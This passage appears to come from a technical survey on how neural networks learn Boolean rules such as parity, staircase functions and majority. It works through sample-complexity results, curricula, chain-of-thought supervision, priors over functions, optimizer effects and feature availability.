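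A wider network can also learn parity from less precise slopes. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) describes the two extremes for identifying any k-sparse parity from a single round of slopes. A single neuron is enough if its slopes are precise enough, while a network with about n^(k−1) hidden neurons can tolerate a fairly large error in each slope.

### Using only the sign of the slope

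Barak and colleagues' theorem for ReLU networks requires about n^(k+1) examples. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to about n^(k−1), ignoring powers of log n. With 100 features, four of them relevant (n = 100, k = 4), the number falls from about ten billion to about one million. Each example contributes to a slope for every feature, so n^(k−1) examples amount to about nᵏ queries, the number the statistical query bound requires.

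At each step, the method shrinks every weight slightly towards zero and also moves it up or down by a fixed amount if its slope exceeds a threshold. With large enough batches, only the slopes for relevant features exceed the threshold, so the weights on irrelevant features shrink towards zero. In neurons whose output weight has the same sign as the product of their relevant weights, the fixed moves offset the shrinking, so the relevant weights keep their size. The number of steps is proportional only to log n.

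Each hidden neuron raises the weighted sum of its inputs to the power k, which makes parity easy to represent. For two features, (x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)² = 4x₁x₂, so two neurons with opposite output weights are enough. In general, the number of neurons needed grows exponentially with k but doesn't depend on n.

The designer of this network must know k in advance, whereas the ReLU networks in Barak and colleagues' experiments adapted to k automatically. The result therefore shows that gradient-based training can reach the bound, but not that ordinary training does. Even at the bound, each additional relevant feature multiplies the number of examples needed by about n.

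### Staircases

The cost falls sharply if the target also contains products of fewer features. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compare the three-feature parity x₁x₂x₃ with the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. The sum takes values between −3 and 3, so the network has to predict a number rather than a yes or no. A network can learn the sum one feature at a time:

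1. Multiplying the target by x₁ turns its first term into 1, and the other terms average to zero. Feature 1 therefore correlates with the target from the start, and the hidden neurons develop large weights on it.
2. Multiplying the target by x₂ turns x₁x₂ into x₁. The neurons now depend strongly on x₁, so there is a clear slope for feature 2.
3. Multiplying by x₃ turns x₁x₂x₃ into x₁x₂. Neurons that depend on both of the first two features can correlate with this product, which gives a slope for feature 3.

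The parity x₁x₂x₃ has no simpler term for the network to learn first. The slope for feature 1 depends on a neuron's correlation with x₂x₃, which is only about 1/n for random starting weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that a number of examples proportional to n is enough to learn the sum but not the parity. A method with fixed features needs about n³ examples for either one, so the sum's extra terms don't help it.

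In *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023), the same researchers, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, extend this idea by defining the *leap* of a target. The leap is the largest number of new features that any product in the target's polynomial introduces, when the products are listed in the order that makes this number smallest. It is 1 for the staircase above and 3 for x₁x₂x₃. They conjecture that the number of training steps grows as n^(L−1) for a leap L of 2 or more, and as n for a leap of 1, ignoring powers of log n.

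The parity of six features has a leap of 6, so learning it should take on the order of n⁵ steps, where n is the total number of features. Adding the parity of three of those six features to the target reduces the leap to 3 and the expected number of steps to the order of n². With 100 features, that is roughly 10,000 steps instead of ten billion.

In one experiment with 100 input features, the target was the sum of x₁ and the parities of the first 5, 9 and 14 features. These terms introduce one, four, four and five new features, respectively. The error fell in separate drops with plateaus between them, as the network learned one term after another.

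The polynomials for the six types of three-feature concept give these leaps:

| Type | Products in the polynomial | Leap |
|---|---|---|
| I | x₁ | 1 |
| II (XOR) | x₁x₂ | 2 |
| III | x₁, x₃, x₁x₂, x₂x₃ | 1 |
| IV (family resemblance) | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₁x₂x₃ | 1 |
| V | x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₃, x₁x₂x₃ | 1 |
| VI (parity) | x₁x₂x₃ | 3 |

Types IV and VI both have degree 3, but Type IV has a leap of only 1 because each of its three relevant features helps predict the label on its own. Types II and VI have the largest leaps and were also the two hardest types for all four meta-learned networks described earlier, but the leap doesn't explain the order of the other four types. The theory also separates XOR from Types III to V only by a power of log n, because the conjectured growth rate is otherwise the same for leaps of 1 and 2.

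The general claim remains a conjecture. In 2023, Abbe and colleagues proved it only for certain functions of normally distributed inputs, and only with a modified training procedure. For Boolean inputs, the claim has exceptions when the coefficients have special values, which can happen in symmetric functions. It also assumes that the relevant features are few compared with n.

### Skewed inputs

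The same parity function can become easier to learn if the inputs change. Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, studied the parity of an odd number of features. In half of their examples, every feature is random. In the other half, the relevant features are either all +1 or all −1, and the rest are random.

When an odd number of features are all equal, their product has the same sign as each of them. Each relevant feature therefore agrees with the label in all of the second half and 50% of the first half, or 75% overall, which is how often a single feature agrees with the majority of three. Irrelevant features still agree with the label only 50% of the time.

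Daniely and Malach proved that the first step of gradient descent is enough to make some hidden neurons pick out the relevant features. These neurons then respond to the sum of those features, which determines the parity. Later steps mainly adjust how the network combines the neurons' outputs. A linear method on fixed features would need a number of features, or weights, exponential in k.

The theorem requires a great many irrelevant features, with k growing no faster than the tenth root of n. To make the relevant features equal, whoever creates the data also has to know which ones they are.

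### From skewed to balanced inputs

Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, found a way to skew the inputs without knowing which features are relevant. They first make every feature +1 with the same high probability, then switch to balanced inputs. Presenting easier examples first is called *curriculum learning*. The experiment with gradually increasing exceptions to Type V was another example.

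Suppose the label is the parity of 20 features out of 100, and each feature is +1 with probability 39/40. Most inputs then have at most one relevant feature at −1, and changing any one relevant feature reverses the label. Each relevant feature has a correlation of about 0.13 with the label, and the irrelevant features have none.

Cornacchia and Mossel trained a network with 100 hidden neurons on this problem. During the skewed phase, its accuracy on balanced inputs stayed at 50%. After the switch, accuracy rose quickly, and the network had learned the parity after 16,000 passes in total. An identical network trained only on balanced inputs made no progress in 25,000 passes. When the researchers changed the probability gradually instead, accuracy also improved gradually.

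The second phase is necessary because skewed examples test only a small part of the rule. At most three of the 20 relevant features are −1 in 99.9% of skewed examples, but in only 0.1% of balanced inputs. A network can therefore fit the skewed examples almost perfectly and still give wrong answers when ten relevant features are −1. But it has learned which features matter, so in the second phase it only has to learn how they combine.

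Cornacchia and Mossel also proved that with a two-phase curriculum, the computing time is at most a fixed power of n, however many features are relevant. For a standard loss function, their proof gives a power of 19, which is far too large to be a practical guarantee. For a less common loss function, the bound is about n³k⁸. Both proofs use convenient starting weights and learning rates.

This strategy fails on some rules. Suppose the label is the parity of one set of features when few features are +1, and the parity of a completely different set when many are. A skewed first phase may then reveal only one of the two sets. Cornacchia and Mossel proved that, for any fixed number of phases, there is a rule of this kind that the network can't learn efficiently. They suspect that changing the skew continuously would solve the problem. In practice, a greater limitation is that someone has to correctly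 label inputs of the chosen kind, while most training sets are fixed in advance.

### Supplying the partial parities

Another way to help is to give the network the answers to smaller parts of the problem. A parity of eight features can be split into seven XORs of two values each. Suppose the features are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, where 1 means present:

| Step | Values to compare | XOR |
|---|---|---|
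| 1 | features 1 and 2: 1, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | features 3 and 4: 1, 1 | 0 |
| 3 | features 5 and 6: 0, 0 | 0 |
| 4 | features 7 and 8: 1, 0 | 1 |
| 5 | results of steps 1 and 2: 1, 0 | 1 |
| 6 | results of steps 3 and 4: 0, 1 | 1 |
| 7 | results of steps 5 and 6: 1, 1 | 0 |

The final result is 0 because four features are present, which is an even number.

A language model uses a *chain of thought* when it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Kim and Suzuki (2024) analyzed a simple version of this for parity in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*. Their one-layer transformer produces one partial parity at a time and can use each one in later steps. They proved that methods relying on approximate slopes can't learn the parity in a reasonable number of training steps when k is proportional to n and the training data contains only the final answers.

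However, the transformer can learn the whole chain of XORs in a single step of gradient descent if every partial parity has its own label and the model receives the correct earlier results during training. If eight of 16 features are relevant, there are 12,870 possible groups of eight, but only 120 possible pairs for the first XOR. There are still only 231 possible pairs for the seventh XOR, when six earlier results are also available.

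Kim and Suzuki made each step easy for the transformer to learn. The transformer takes a weighted average of the earlier values, coded as +1 and −1, and training adjusts only the weights. If all the weight is split equally between the right two values, the average is +1 or −1 when they match and 0 when they differ. A fixed function then converts both +1 and −1 to +1, and 0 to −1. This gives the biconditional, which is the product of the two values. At the start of training, all the values have equal weight. Because the fixed function is curved, its output contains a small amount of every product of two values, including the right one. The slope of the loss is therefore larger for the weights on the right two values than for the other weights.

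The transformer can also learn without receiving correct earlier results. An early mistake could then make later results wrong, so Kim and Suzuki add extra data to detect steps that are still uninformative and a filter to block their output. The number of training steps then grows only logarithmically. The partial parities still need labels, which depend on which features are relevant, so whoever prepares the data has already done the search that is hard for gradient descent, as with Daniely and Malach's inputs.

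In the comments on *A circuit prior in NN-bayes*, a forum post about learning theory, one researcher reports that ordinary training also works well when a network has to output all the partial parities at once, instead of one after another. With 16 features, a collaborator's networks first learned parities of four and eight features in their early layers and then combined them. These observations are informal and unpublished, but they fit the earlier experiment in which extra labels for the slopes of individual lines made their parity much easier to learn.

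Revealing even one part of the answer can considerably reduce the number of examples a network needs to learn parity. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) studies a training method that shows a model part of a correct solution and has it complete the rest. In the paper's parity example, revealing one relevant value turns a three-feature parity into a two-feature one. A network can learn the two-feature parity from a number of examples roughly proportional to the length of the input. The conjecture about leaps implies that ordinary training on the three-feature parity would need roughly the square of that length.

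## Which rule does a network choose when many fit?

When a network trains on only some of the possible inputs, many rules usually fit its examples. Seven binary features give 128 possible inputs. If training covers 64 of them, each of the other 64 could have either label, so 2⁶⁴ rules, or about 18 quintillion, fit the examples perfectly. A learner that picked one of these rules at random would get about half of the unseen inputs wrong. Networks often do much better than that, so they must favor some of these rules over others.

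One explanation is that most of the weight settings that fit the examples compute simple rules, so even one picked at random would usually generalize. Another is that gradient descent reaches simple rules first and stops once it has one that fits.

### Drawing networks at random

Researchers can give a network random weights, record its answer to every input, and repeat this many times to see whether some rules are more likely than others before training. The share of these random networks that produce a given rule is that rule's probability in the *prior over functions*.

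*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports up to ten billion random draws of the parameters of a network with seven input features and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU neurons. Some rules came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all 2¹²⁸ rules had been equally likely. The probabilities followed *Zipf's law*, in which the second most common rule is half as likely as the most common one, the third is a third as likely, and so on. The fitted curve gives the most common rule about 1.1% of all draws and the rarest rules a probability about 39 orders of magnitude lower. Ten billion draws can cover only about the first eight of those orders, so the rest is extrapolation.

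All the common rules had answer tables that compress well by the Lempel-Ziv method. Valle Pérez and colleagues describe the pattern with an upper limit,

P ≤ 2^(−aK + b),

where P is a rule's probability, K is its complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network. Under this limit a complex rule can't be common, but a simple rule can still be rare. The probabilities also correlated with the length of a rule's shortest formula and with its sensitivity. These measures roughly agree for most rules, so the overall pattern doesn't show which of them the preference really follows. Parity is a better test, because it compresses very well but has the highest possible sensitivity.

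In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved where part of the preference comes from by studying a single neuron with random weights and a threshold fixed at zero. The table shows a case with two features, coded 1 or 0, and weights of size 2 and 1.

| Weights | Total for 00 | Total for 01 | Total for 10 | Total for 11 | Inputs that switch the neuron on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2, +1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
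| +2, −1 | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| −2, +1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| −2, −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0 |

Each combination of signs switches the neuron on for a different number of inputs. Mingard and colleagues proved this for any number of features and almost any sizes of weights. If all combinations of signs are equally likely, so is every count from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. A neuron with seven features therefore has a 1 in 128 chance of outputting "no" for every input, and the same chance of outputting "yes" for exactly 64 inputs. Only one rule has no "yes" outputs, while a great many have 64, so each of those is much rarer on average. Mingard and colleagues call this a bias towards low *entropy*, meaning towards rules that give nearly all inputs the same output. They also proved that in very wide networks, each added ReLU layer strengthens the bias.

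This bias can't explain why networks choose majority over parity, because with an odd number of features both rules give "yes" for exactly half of all inputs. The reason must be some other difference between equally balanced rules. Among such rules, Mingard and colleagues often found a further bias towards simplicity, but they did not prove that it exists.

### Why the preference has to be exponential

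A preference in untrained networks matters only if it carries over to trained ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the strength of the preference. They used tanh neurons, which have a smooth S-shaped response, because the scale of the random weights barely affects the preference in ReLU networks. In a deep tanh network, larger random weights make small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so the network's answers look more like random labels.

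Mingard and colleagues used networks with seven input features and ten layers of 40 neurons, and varied the standard deviation of the starting weights from 1 to 8. For target rules of varying complexity, they trained networks from 1,000 random starts until each fitted 64 of the 128 possible inputs, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, networks with a standard deviation of 1 made far fewer errors than those with a standard deviation of 8. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on the most complex ones. When the researchers looked at individual targets, they found that networks with a standard deviation of 1 typically learned a rule simpler than the target, while those with a standard deviation of 8 typically learned a more complex one.

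The second group's failure is surprising, because those networks were also biased towards simple rules. Before training, their simplest rules were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. But complex rules far outnumber simple ones, with about 2ᴷ rules at complexity K. The table shows the combined probability of all the rules at each level of complexity, relative to the figure at the top of the third column.

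| Complexity K | Number of rules | Combined probability if each has 2^(−K) | Combined probability if each has 2^(−0.9K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10⁶ | 1 | 4 |
| 60 | about 10¹⁸ | 1 | 64 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 1 | 1,024 |

If the preference for simple rules exactly offsets the growth in the number of rules with complexity, all levels of complexity are equally likely, and a simple rule that fits the examples has a good chance of being chosen. If the preference is only slightly weaker, complex rules dominate. Mingard and colleagues measured a nearly flat distribution across levels of complexity at a weight scale of 1, and one heavily skewed towards complex rules at a scale of 8.

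Changing the starting weights also changes how gradient descent proceeds, so the errors might have nothing to do with the prior. To address this, Mingard and colleagues used untrained networks to predict the results of training. A rule that is wrong on a share ε of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 64 examples, this is 3.8% if the rule is wrong on 5% of inputs, but about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ if it is wrong on half. The researchers multiplied the prior by this probability, using some approximations, to predict how complex the learned rules would be. The predictions matched the main pattern in trained networks for three targets, several sizes of training set and both weight scales.

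Larger starting weights also led to more errors on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). This fits the same explanation, but Mingard and colleagues could not make the same prediction for images, because nobody can list all the rules for them.

### Networks as lists of conditions

The studies above measure complexity by compression, which has no obvious connection to what a network's neurons do. *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data* (Mingard, Seier and colleagues, 2025) uses a network that corresponds exactly to a formula, an OR of ANDs. Mingard's doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), gives the details.

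Each hidden neuron stands for one condition. Its weight is +1 for a feature that must be present, −1 for one that must be absent, and 0 for one that doesn't matter. The output is "yes" if any condition holds, and a final sign can reverse all the answers. The formula's length is the number of non-zero weights in the first layer, so the shortest formula for a rule gives the network with the fewest such weights.

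For four features, the network has eight hidden neurons and 32 first-layer weights, each drawn at random from the three values. Parity needs eight conditions that each mention all four features, so each neuron must represent a different one of these conditions. That gives 8! suitable settings out of 3³², a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. If all 65,536 concepts were equally likely, parity would be about 700,000 times as common. In 100 million draws, Mingard found all but 631 concepts, and parity was among those missing. For seven features and 64 neurons, the same calculation gives parity a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹²⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁹ if all rules were equally likely.

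Mingard and colleagues then trained networks of this kind on between 16 and 96 of the 128 inputs with seven features. Each weight could take only three values, so the error had no slope to follow, and they used a random search that tends to keep weight changes that reduce the error. The networks eventually learned parities of up to four features, but on parities of six or seven they never did better than guessing. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large weights, helped with the shorter parities. With it, a network learning four-feature parity found exactly the eight conditions of the shortest formula, which has 32 literals. The penalty did not help with seven-feature parity, whose shortest formula has 448 literals.

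With seven-feature parity, more training data made answers on unseen inputs less accurate. Mingard explains why with a four-feature example. Suppose a learner sees the first eight of the 16 inputs in counting order and chooses the shortest formula that fits. The first feature is absent in all eight, so the learner ignores it and chooses the parity of the other three. It gets the remaining eight inputs wrong because the first feature is present in all of them. A learner that sees only the first four inputs would choose the parity of two features and get four of the remaining 12 right.

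The prior of this network also predicts what happened when Thornton left out one of the 16 cases of four-feature parity. Counting weight settings as before, parity with one exception is 9.75 times as likely as parity itself. One way to write it needs only seven conditions, which leaves one neuron free. The other needs eight, but some of them can omit a feature. A network drawn at random from those that fit the other 15 cases would therefore be wrong on the missing case 91% of the time. Thornton's networks, which had ordinary weights and learned by gradient descent, also did much worse than chance on it.

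Ordinary networks don't have to represent parity as a list of conditions, though. They can use the counting scheme described earlier, which needs only one hidden neuron per feature. The length of a rule written as an OR of ANDs is also a poor general guide to which rules networks tend to learn, because majority is long in that form too (140 literals for seven features) and networks learn it easily.

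Neural networks seem to find an OR of ANDs when a short one exists. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025), a small trained network computed the ANDs in its first layer and the OR in its second. Even the weights of a network trained on an AND of ORs looked more like an OR of ANDs, though the paper gives only one example.

### Simple rules come first

Gradient descent also favours simple rules because it tends to learn them first. According to Mingard's thesis, Kalimeris and colleagues found in 2019 that a nearly linear rule accounts for almost all of a network's performance early in training, and that the network learns more complex parts of the target later. The staircase functions and the rule and exceptions of Type V were learned in the same order. This order affects the final choice because the slopes shrink as the loss falls, so once a simple rule fits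 every example, little pushes the network towards a more complex one.

Learning simple patterns first misleads networks on parity. In a random sample of 64 of the 128 inputs, most features will correlate slightly with the parity of all seven features by chance. Each feature's correlation over all 128 inputs is zero, so its correlation in the other 64 must be exactly the reverse. The same is true of every product of fewer than seven features. So a network that learns from these patterns picks up evidence that is wrong for the inputs it hasn't seen. This generalizes Thornton's explanation for his missing case and shows that learning simple patterns first would produce the same errors as the prior over functions.

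Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, show how simplicity can arise in the hidden layer. When a network starts from very small weights, its outputs are at first close to zero, so the neurons hardly affect one another. Each neuron grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how well its output correlates with the labels. Neurons that point in the directions with the highest correlation soon become much larger than the others.

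XOR-like data has four such directions. If the XOR table is turned by 45 degrees, two clusters of members lie north and south of a center point, and two clusters of non-members lie east and west. A neuron pointing north responds only to the northern cluster, so its output is good evidence of membership. If it points 20 degrees towards the east, its response is 0.94 to the northern cluster and 0.34 to the eastern one, so its net signal falls to 0.60. If it points halfway between the two, the responses cancel and the neuron doesn't grow at first, but training still turns it towards one of the clusters.

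Tsoy and Konstantinov proved that the number of important directions does not depend on the number of neurons. When they trained a network with 4,096 hidden neurons on data of this kind, almost all the neurons ended up pointing in one of four directions, and the few others had smaller weights. The network behaved almost as if it had four neurons. In theory, if training continues, only the four directions eventually remain. That part of the proof assumes that a four-neuron network converges in a particular way, an assumption they checked in simulations.

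A network with small starting weights can therefore still learn XOR, and it ends up as one of the simplest networks that can compute it. But the theory requires every irrelevant feature to stay close to zero, so it doesn't cover XOR problems whose irrelevant features vary as much as the relevant ones.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also looked for a loss of information late in training, using images that showed a digit above a photograph. During training, the digit always revealed the photograph's category, so it was a *shortcut*, a pattern that works only on the training data. At various stages, they trained a simple classifier to recognize the photographs from the network's last-layer activity on images with unrelated digits. The classifier's accuracy peaked at about 45%, compared with around 90% for a network trained on photographs alone. Between 64 and 256 passes through the data, the classifier's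 accuracy fell by about eight percentage points. When they removed a mild penalty on the classifier's weights, accuracy no longer fell, but the classifier needed much larger weights. This suggests that the information about the photographs had become fainter but had not disappeared.

### Architecture or optimizer?

Researchers disagree about whether the preference for simple rules comes mainly from the architecture, which determines the prior over functions, or from the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts the weights. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the common view that gradient-based training itself favors solutions that generalize.

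Valle Pérez and colleagues argued instead that gradient descent is not the fundamental source of the preference. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by an overlapping group of researchers, compared the probability that stochastic gradient descent ends up with a given rule to the probability of getting that rule by drawing at random from all the networks that fit the examples. The two probabilities correlated closely for a range of standard networks and datasets. The paper concludes that the optimizer is not the primary source of the preference, but it also reports smaller differences between the two probabilities. Mingard's thesis adds that changing the learning rate or the number of examples per step can systematically shift which rules a network learns. So the claim is mainly about why networks generalize at all, and the optimizer may still explain why some trained networks do better than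 others.

Bronstein, Brutzkus and Globerson (2022), in *On the inductive bias of neural networks for learning read-once DNFs*, provide some evidence that the optimizer is responsible for the choice. They studied ORs of ANDs in which each feature appears only once. Gradient methods found compact networks whose neurons matched the conditions in the formula, even though many other networks also fit the examples perfectly. But compact networks might occupy most of the weight space that fits the examples, in which case a random choice from that space would usually find them too.

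To test whether networks need gradient descent to generalize, researchers use *guess and check*, which means drawing random weights until a network fits the examples. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) describes conflicting results from two earlier studies. Chiang and colleagues found that guess and check generalizes about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in that study and found that guess and check generalizes worse, especially in wide networks.

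Alexander and colleagues proved that the answer can depend on the network's shape. Their task was to reconstruct a table of numbers with a simple pattern from a limited set of measurements, using a network that multiplies several tables of weights together. As the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than ignoring the measurements. Each entry in the product is a sum of more and more random terms, so the entries become nearly independent, and fitting the measurements doesn't help predict the rest of the table. As the network gets deeper, guess and check improves until it is perfect. In their experiments, gradient descent worked well throughout. The result for width covers linear networks and some others, including tanh, but not ReLU. The result for depth covers only linear networks, and neither result concerns Boolean concepts.

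For ReLU networks, there is a more favorable result. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a large network drawn at random from all those that fit the examples. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can compute the target. There are then a great many ways to set the weights of a large network of width W and depth D so that it does almost the same thing. Madhow and Wang proved that, with high probability, the large network's error rate is at most about

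wdWD / m,

where m is the number of examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also proved a weaker guarantee for data in which some labels are wrong.

This theorem applies to parity, because a ReLU version of the counting scheme needs only n hidden neurons for n features. If the large network's size grows only as a fixed power of n, the number of examples it needs does too, while the number of possible inputs grows as 2ⁿ. With enough features, a network chosen at random from those that fit a tiny fraction of the inputs would therefore get parity right on almost all of them. The theorem is no help with seven features, because its upper limit on the error is far above 100%.

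Nobody could carry out that random choice in practice, because finding a network that fits 100 examples would take about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses if each guess had an even chance of matching each label. Gradient descent is much faster on most problems, but in the experiments by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues it made no progress on parity at around 30 features. With enough examples, the architecture would favor parity among the rules that fit, so the main obstacle with many features is the search. Cornacchia and Mossel's experiment also shows how much the search matters, because a network that started with skewed inputs learned a parity that an identical network failed to learn.

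## Do networks prefer rules that use few features or many?

Two common claims about neural networks seem to contradict each other. One is that networks prefer rules with few relevant features, and the other is that they spread their weight over every feature that helps predict the label, even when one would be enough. The earlier results support both, since parity gets much harder with each added feature, while majority stays easy even with 101 features.

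### One defining feature and nine typical ones

Suppose a category has one defining feature that always matches the label, as feathers do for birds. It also has nine typical features, such as flying and singing, that each match the label 80% of the time, independently of one another. A learner could rely on the defining feature alone or add up the typical ones.

A linear model is a single neuron with no hidden layer. As before, if all its weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of the feature and the label, which is 2p − 1 for a feature that matches the label with probability p. After this step, the weights are proportional to 1.0 for the defining feature and 0.6 for each typical one. The defining feature has the largest single weight, but the weights of the nine typical features add up to 5.4. If all nine conflict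 with the defining feature, the total is 1.0 − 5.4 = −4.4, and the model follows the typical features.

Six conflicts are enough to override the defining feature, since 1.0 + 3 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.6 = −0.8. Only 0.3% of examples have that many, so the model is already right 99.7% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary examples is therefore almost no evidence of which of the two rules it has learned.

Further training can correct this if the data contain every combination of features. The *margin* of a linear rule is the distance from its boundary to the nearest example. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) explain in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that gradient descent on the usual classification losses eventually approaches the rule with the largest margin, if a linear rule can fit the data. Let a be the weight on the defining feature and b the weight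 on each typical one. In the hardest examples, all nine typical features conflict with the defining one, and the total is a − 9b. Any positive b makes this total smaller, so the largest-margin rule puts all the weight on the defining feature.

But the correction is very slow, because the slopes shrink as the model fits its examples better. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that an unreliable feature's influence, relative to that of reliable ones, falls only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). The more predictive the unreliable feature is, the longer this takes. The table shows the same kind of calculation for the ten features, using the exponential loss, a standard choice, and very small steps.

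| Training time | Weight on the defining feature | Combined weight on the nine typical features | Conflicts needed for a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 4.3 | 6 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 6.2 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | 6.2 | no number is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 11.8 | 6.2 | no number is enough |

The typical features never lose the weight they gain early in training. The defining feature overtakes them at a training time of about 3,700 only because its own weight keeps growing. Its weight would take until a training time of about 10²⁸ to reach ten times their combined weight.

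With few examples, even unlimited training may not help. All nine typical features conflict with the defining one in only about one example in two million, so most training sets contain no such example. Suppose the data include every combination with up to three conflicts and none with more. The total for the hardest examples is now a + 6b − 3b = a + 3b, so weight on the typical features increases the margin. The largest-margin rule gives the defining feature three times the weight of each typical feature (a = 3b), so the nine typical features together outweigh it by three to one.

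Nagarajan and colleagues also checked whether slow correction affects networks with hidden layers. They added an unreliable feature to images so that it matched the label in half of them, then copied the matching images until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Copying an example doesn't change any margin, but networks trained on the unbalanced set relied more on the unreliable feature.

### Squared and absolute weights

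The largest-margin rule has the smallest sum of squared weights among the rules that give every example a total of at least 1 on the correct side. A learner that instead minimizes the sum of absolute weights can learn a different rule from the same data. The table compares two rules for the data with up to three conflicts. Both rules give the hardest examples a total of exactly 1.

| Rule | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights |
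|---|---|---|
| 1 on the defining feature, 0 on the others | 1 | 1 |
| 1/2 on the defining feature, 1/6 on each typical one | 1/2 | 2 |

Penalizing the squares of the weights favors spreading weight over many features, because one large weight is penalized more than several small ones with the same sum. Ten weights of 0.1 have a sum of squares of 0.1, compared with 1 for a single weight of 1. Penalizing absolute values removes this advantage, so the weight goes to the features that raise the total for the hardest example most per unit. One unit of weight on the defining feature adds 1 to that total. The same unit shared equally among the nine typical features adds only a third, because three of them count against the right answer.

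### Large and small starting weights

Even without an explicit penalty, the size of the starting weights can have a similar effect. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) analyzed a simple network in which the effective weight on each feature is u² − v². Both u and v start at the same value, α, so every effective weight starts at zero. Training changes u and v at rates proportional to their current sizes.

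If α is large, u and v hardly change in relative terms, and the effective weights grow as they would in an ordinary linear model. If α is small, u and v must grow exponentially, and the feature with the steepest slope ends up with a much larger weight than the others. Suppose the slopes for the one defining feature and the nine typical ones stay in the ratio 1.0 to 0.6. With α = 10, by the time the defining feature has an effective weight of 1, the typical ones have 0.6 each, or 5.4 together. With α = 0.01, they have only 0.025 each, or 0.23 together, so they no longer outweigh the defining feature.

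Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for squared error, very large starting weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of squares, and very small ones lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values. Researchers call the first case the *lazy* or *kernel* regime and the second the *rich* regime. The rich regime needs far less data when few features matter. Ignoring constant factors, if five features out of 1,000 are relevant, it needs about 35 examples, while the lazy regime needs about 1,000.

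Ordinary networks fall between these extremes. In experiments, Woodworth and colleagues found that deep ReLU networks with standard starting weights are at the edge of the lazy regime. In their simpler models, extra layers made the rich regime easier to reach, while extra width favored the lazy one. According to *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020), networks trained to classify reach the rich regime even from large starting weights if training continues for long enough.

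The optimizer can also affect how many features a network uses. Adam, the usual optimizer for large language models, divides each slope by a measure of its recent size. On the first step, this moves every weight by the same amount, so all ten features would get equal weight and the nine typical ones together would count nine times as much as the defining one. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of ReLU network with gradient descent and with Adam on data with two informative features. The network used only one of them when trained with gradient descent and both when trained with Adam.

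In that experiment, the feature that gradient descent ignored had the same average value in both categories, so it didn't help a linear rule. When many features are informative on their own, gradient descent can also spread weight across them. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Feature Averaging* for data made of clusters, each with its own distinguishing feature. Each hidden neuron learned an average of these features instead of specializing in one.

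### Predictivity and availability

The ten features in the example differ only in *predictivity*, which is how often a feature agrees with the label. Real features also differ in *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract them from the input.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) gave networks 32 binary inputs. Half encoded an easy feature that a linear rule can extract, and half encoded a hard one that requires XOR. The hard feature always had a predictivity of 0.9, while the easy feature's ranged from 0.5 to 1. When the two conflict, the best policy is to follow the more predictive one, but the networks already relied mainly on the easy feature when its predictivity was only 0.8.

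In a second experiment, two visual features both predicted the label perfectly. In their representations, the trained networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. A simple classifier could also recover colour most easily from an untrained network, followed by shape and then texture. Sometimes training made the neglected feature harder to recover. So a network can concentrate on one of two equally predictive features if that feature is easier to recover before training.

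Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, varied availability directly. They generated two numerical features, a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut that was no more predictive, and mixed them into 100 inputs. They then made the shortcut more available by amplifying it. Amplifying a feature can mean increasing its size or copying it into more inputs. In the first training step of a linear model, four copies of a feature have the same effect as one copy of twice the size. A group of typical features that carry the same information therefore acts like one highly available feature.

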